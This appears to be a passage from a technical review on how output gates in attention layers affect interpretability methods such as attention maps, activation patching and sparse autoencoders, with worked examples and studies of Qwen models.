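*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that idle heads in a gated model do not need a sink, so looking for sinks can miss them. A head might put 90% of its attention on a relevant word while its gate passes on only 1% of the head's output. The attention map would make the connection look strong, even though it hardly affects the model.

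Attention maps were already incomplete without gates. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, present a tool for tracing information through a model, which they demonstrate on the ungated Gemma-3-4B. It weights each source token by its attention weight times the length of its value vector, so a sink with a short value vector counts for little. In a gated model, the corresponding measure is

a_ij ‖g_i ⊙ v_j‖

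The earlier example of a head with two visible tokens shows how head-wise and element-wise gates differ. The attention weights were 0.75 and 0.25, and the value vectors were (2, −4) and (6, 4). Without a gate, the tokens' contributions have lengths of about 3.4 and 1.8. A head-wise gate of 0.1 reduces them to 0.34 and 0.18, which leaves their ratio unchanged. An element-wise gate of (0.9, 0.1) makes them almost equal, at 1.38 and 1.35. So head-wise gates matter when researchers compare heads, while element-wise gates can also change which tokens contribute most within a head. A more exact measure would apply the output projection before taking the length.

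Researchers can also examine the gate values. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* maps them by layer, head and token. The values varied widely, and in layers where sinks left a strong pattern in the attention output, the gates tended to close more at sink-related positions and in certain heads. *What Layers When* (2025) uses similar heat maps for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but its gates act on whole attention and feed-forward blocks, so their values can't be broken down by head.

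A head with a gate value of 0.1 can still make a large contribution, because training can enlarge the output projection to compensate. Comparing a head's gate with its own values at other tokens, or measuring the length of the gated output, is more informative. Averaging a gate over dimensions can also hide differences in what the head writes. In the city example, the gates (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both average 0.5, although the head writes different information.

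Gates also complicate activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. If they copy a head's output before the gate, a closed gate in the second run can hide the effect, even if the output contains the relevant information. If they copy it after the gate, they also transfer the first run's gate values. Doing both would help separate the effect of the information from the effect of the gate.

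### Studies of gated models

Patching has already produced detailed results in a gated model. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) copied Qwen3.6-27B's head outputs after the gate. The prompts contained the same passage but different instructions, some of which required the model to identify the passage's language. Mazaheri read the hidden states with a Jacobian lens, which translates an intermediate hidden state into words by approximating the average effect of the remaining layers.

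Attention in the middle layers was the main route by which information about the language reached the position where the model needed it. At layer 39 of 64, copying only the attention output had 85% of the effect of copying the whole hidden state. Mazaheri found a similar pattern at the same relative depth in a dense model from another family. The "gate" he argues against is a supposed mechanism that controls which information a model can report, not an output gate. The study was not designed to test how output gates affect interpretability.

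The hybrid design of these models may be a bigger obstacle to using attention maps than the gate is. Only a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.6-27B use softmax attention, as in Qwen3.5. The others are Gated DeltaNet layers, and *TokenGate* (2026) notes that these have no attention weights to map. Mazaheri's second task required the model to track objects as they swapped places. He found that a linear-attention layer also carried much of the information, but he could not divide its effect among heads.

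*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides sparse autoencoders for both ungated Qwen3 and gated Qwen3.5 models. A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for a recognizable concept. *Qwen-Scope* uses 50 or 100 directions per hidden state, out of at least 32,000.

Hidden states with very large norms interfere with autoencoder training. With a squared-error loss, a hidden state whose norm is 100 times larger than the others can contribute 10,000 times as much to the loss. The Qwen team therefore excluded hidden states with extreme norms. These occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token, so the resulting autoencoders may describe that token poorly.

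Both of these models lack output gates, which fits the expectation that gating reduces the need for such filtering. But the pattern is weak evidence about the gate, because the team does not single out the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also lacks output gates, and because the Qwen3.5 models also differ from Qwen3 in their linear-attention layers.

No one appears to have directly tested whether output gates make a model easier or harder to interpret overall. Researchers could do this by training sparse autoencoders on two models that differ only in the gate, or by tracing the same circuit in both. The two Qwen models from the probing comparison are public, so they could start with those. They would need to standardize the hidden states first, or the ungated model might again do worse only because of its massive activations.
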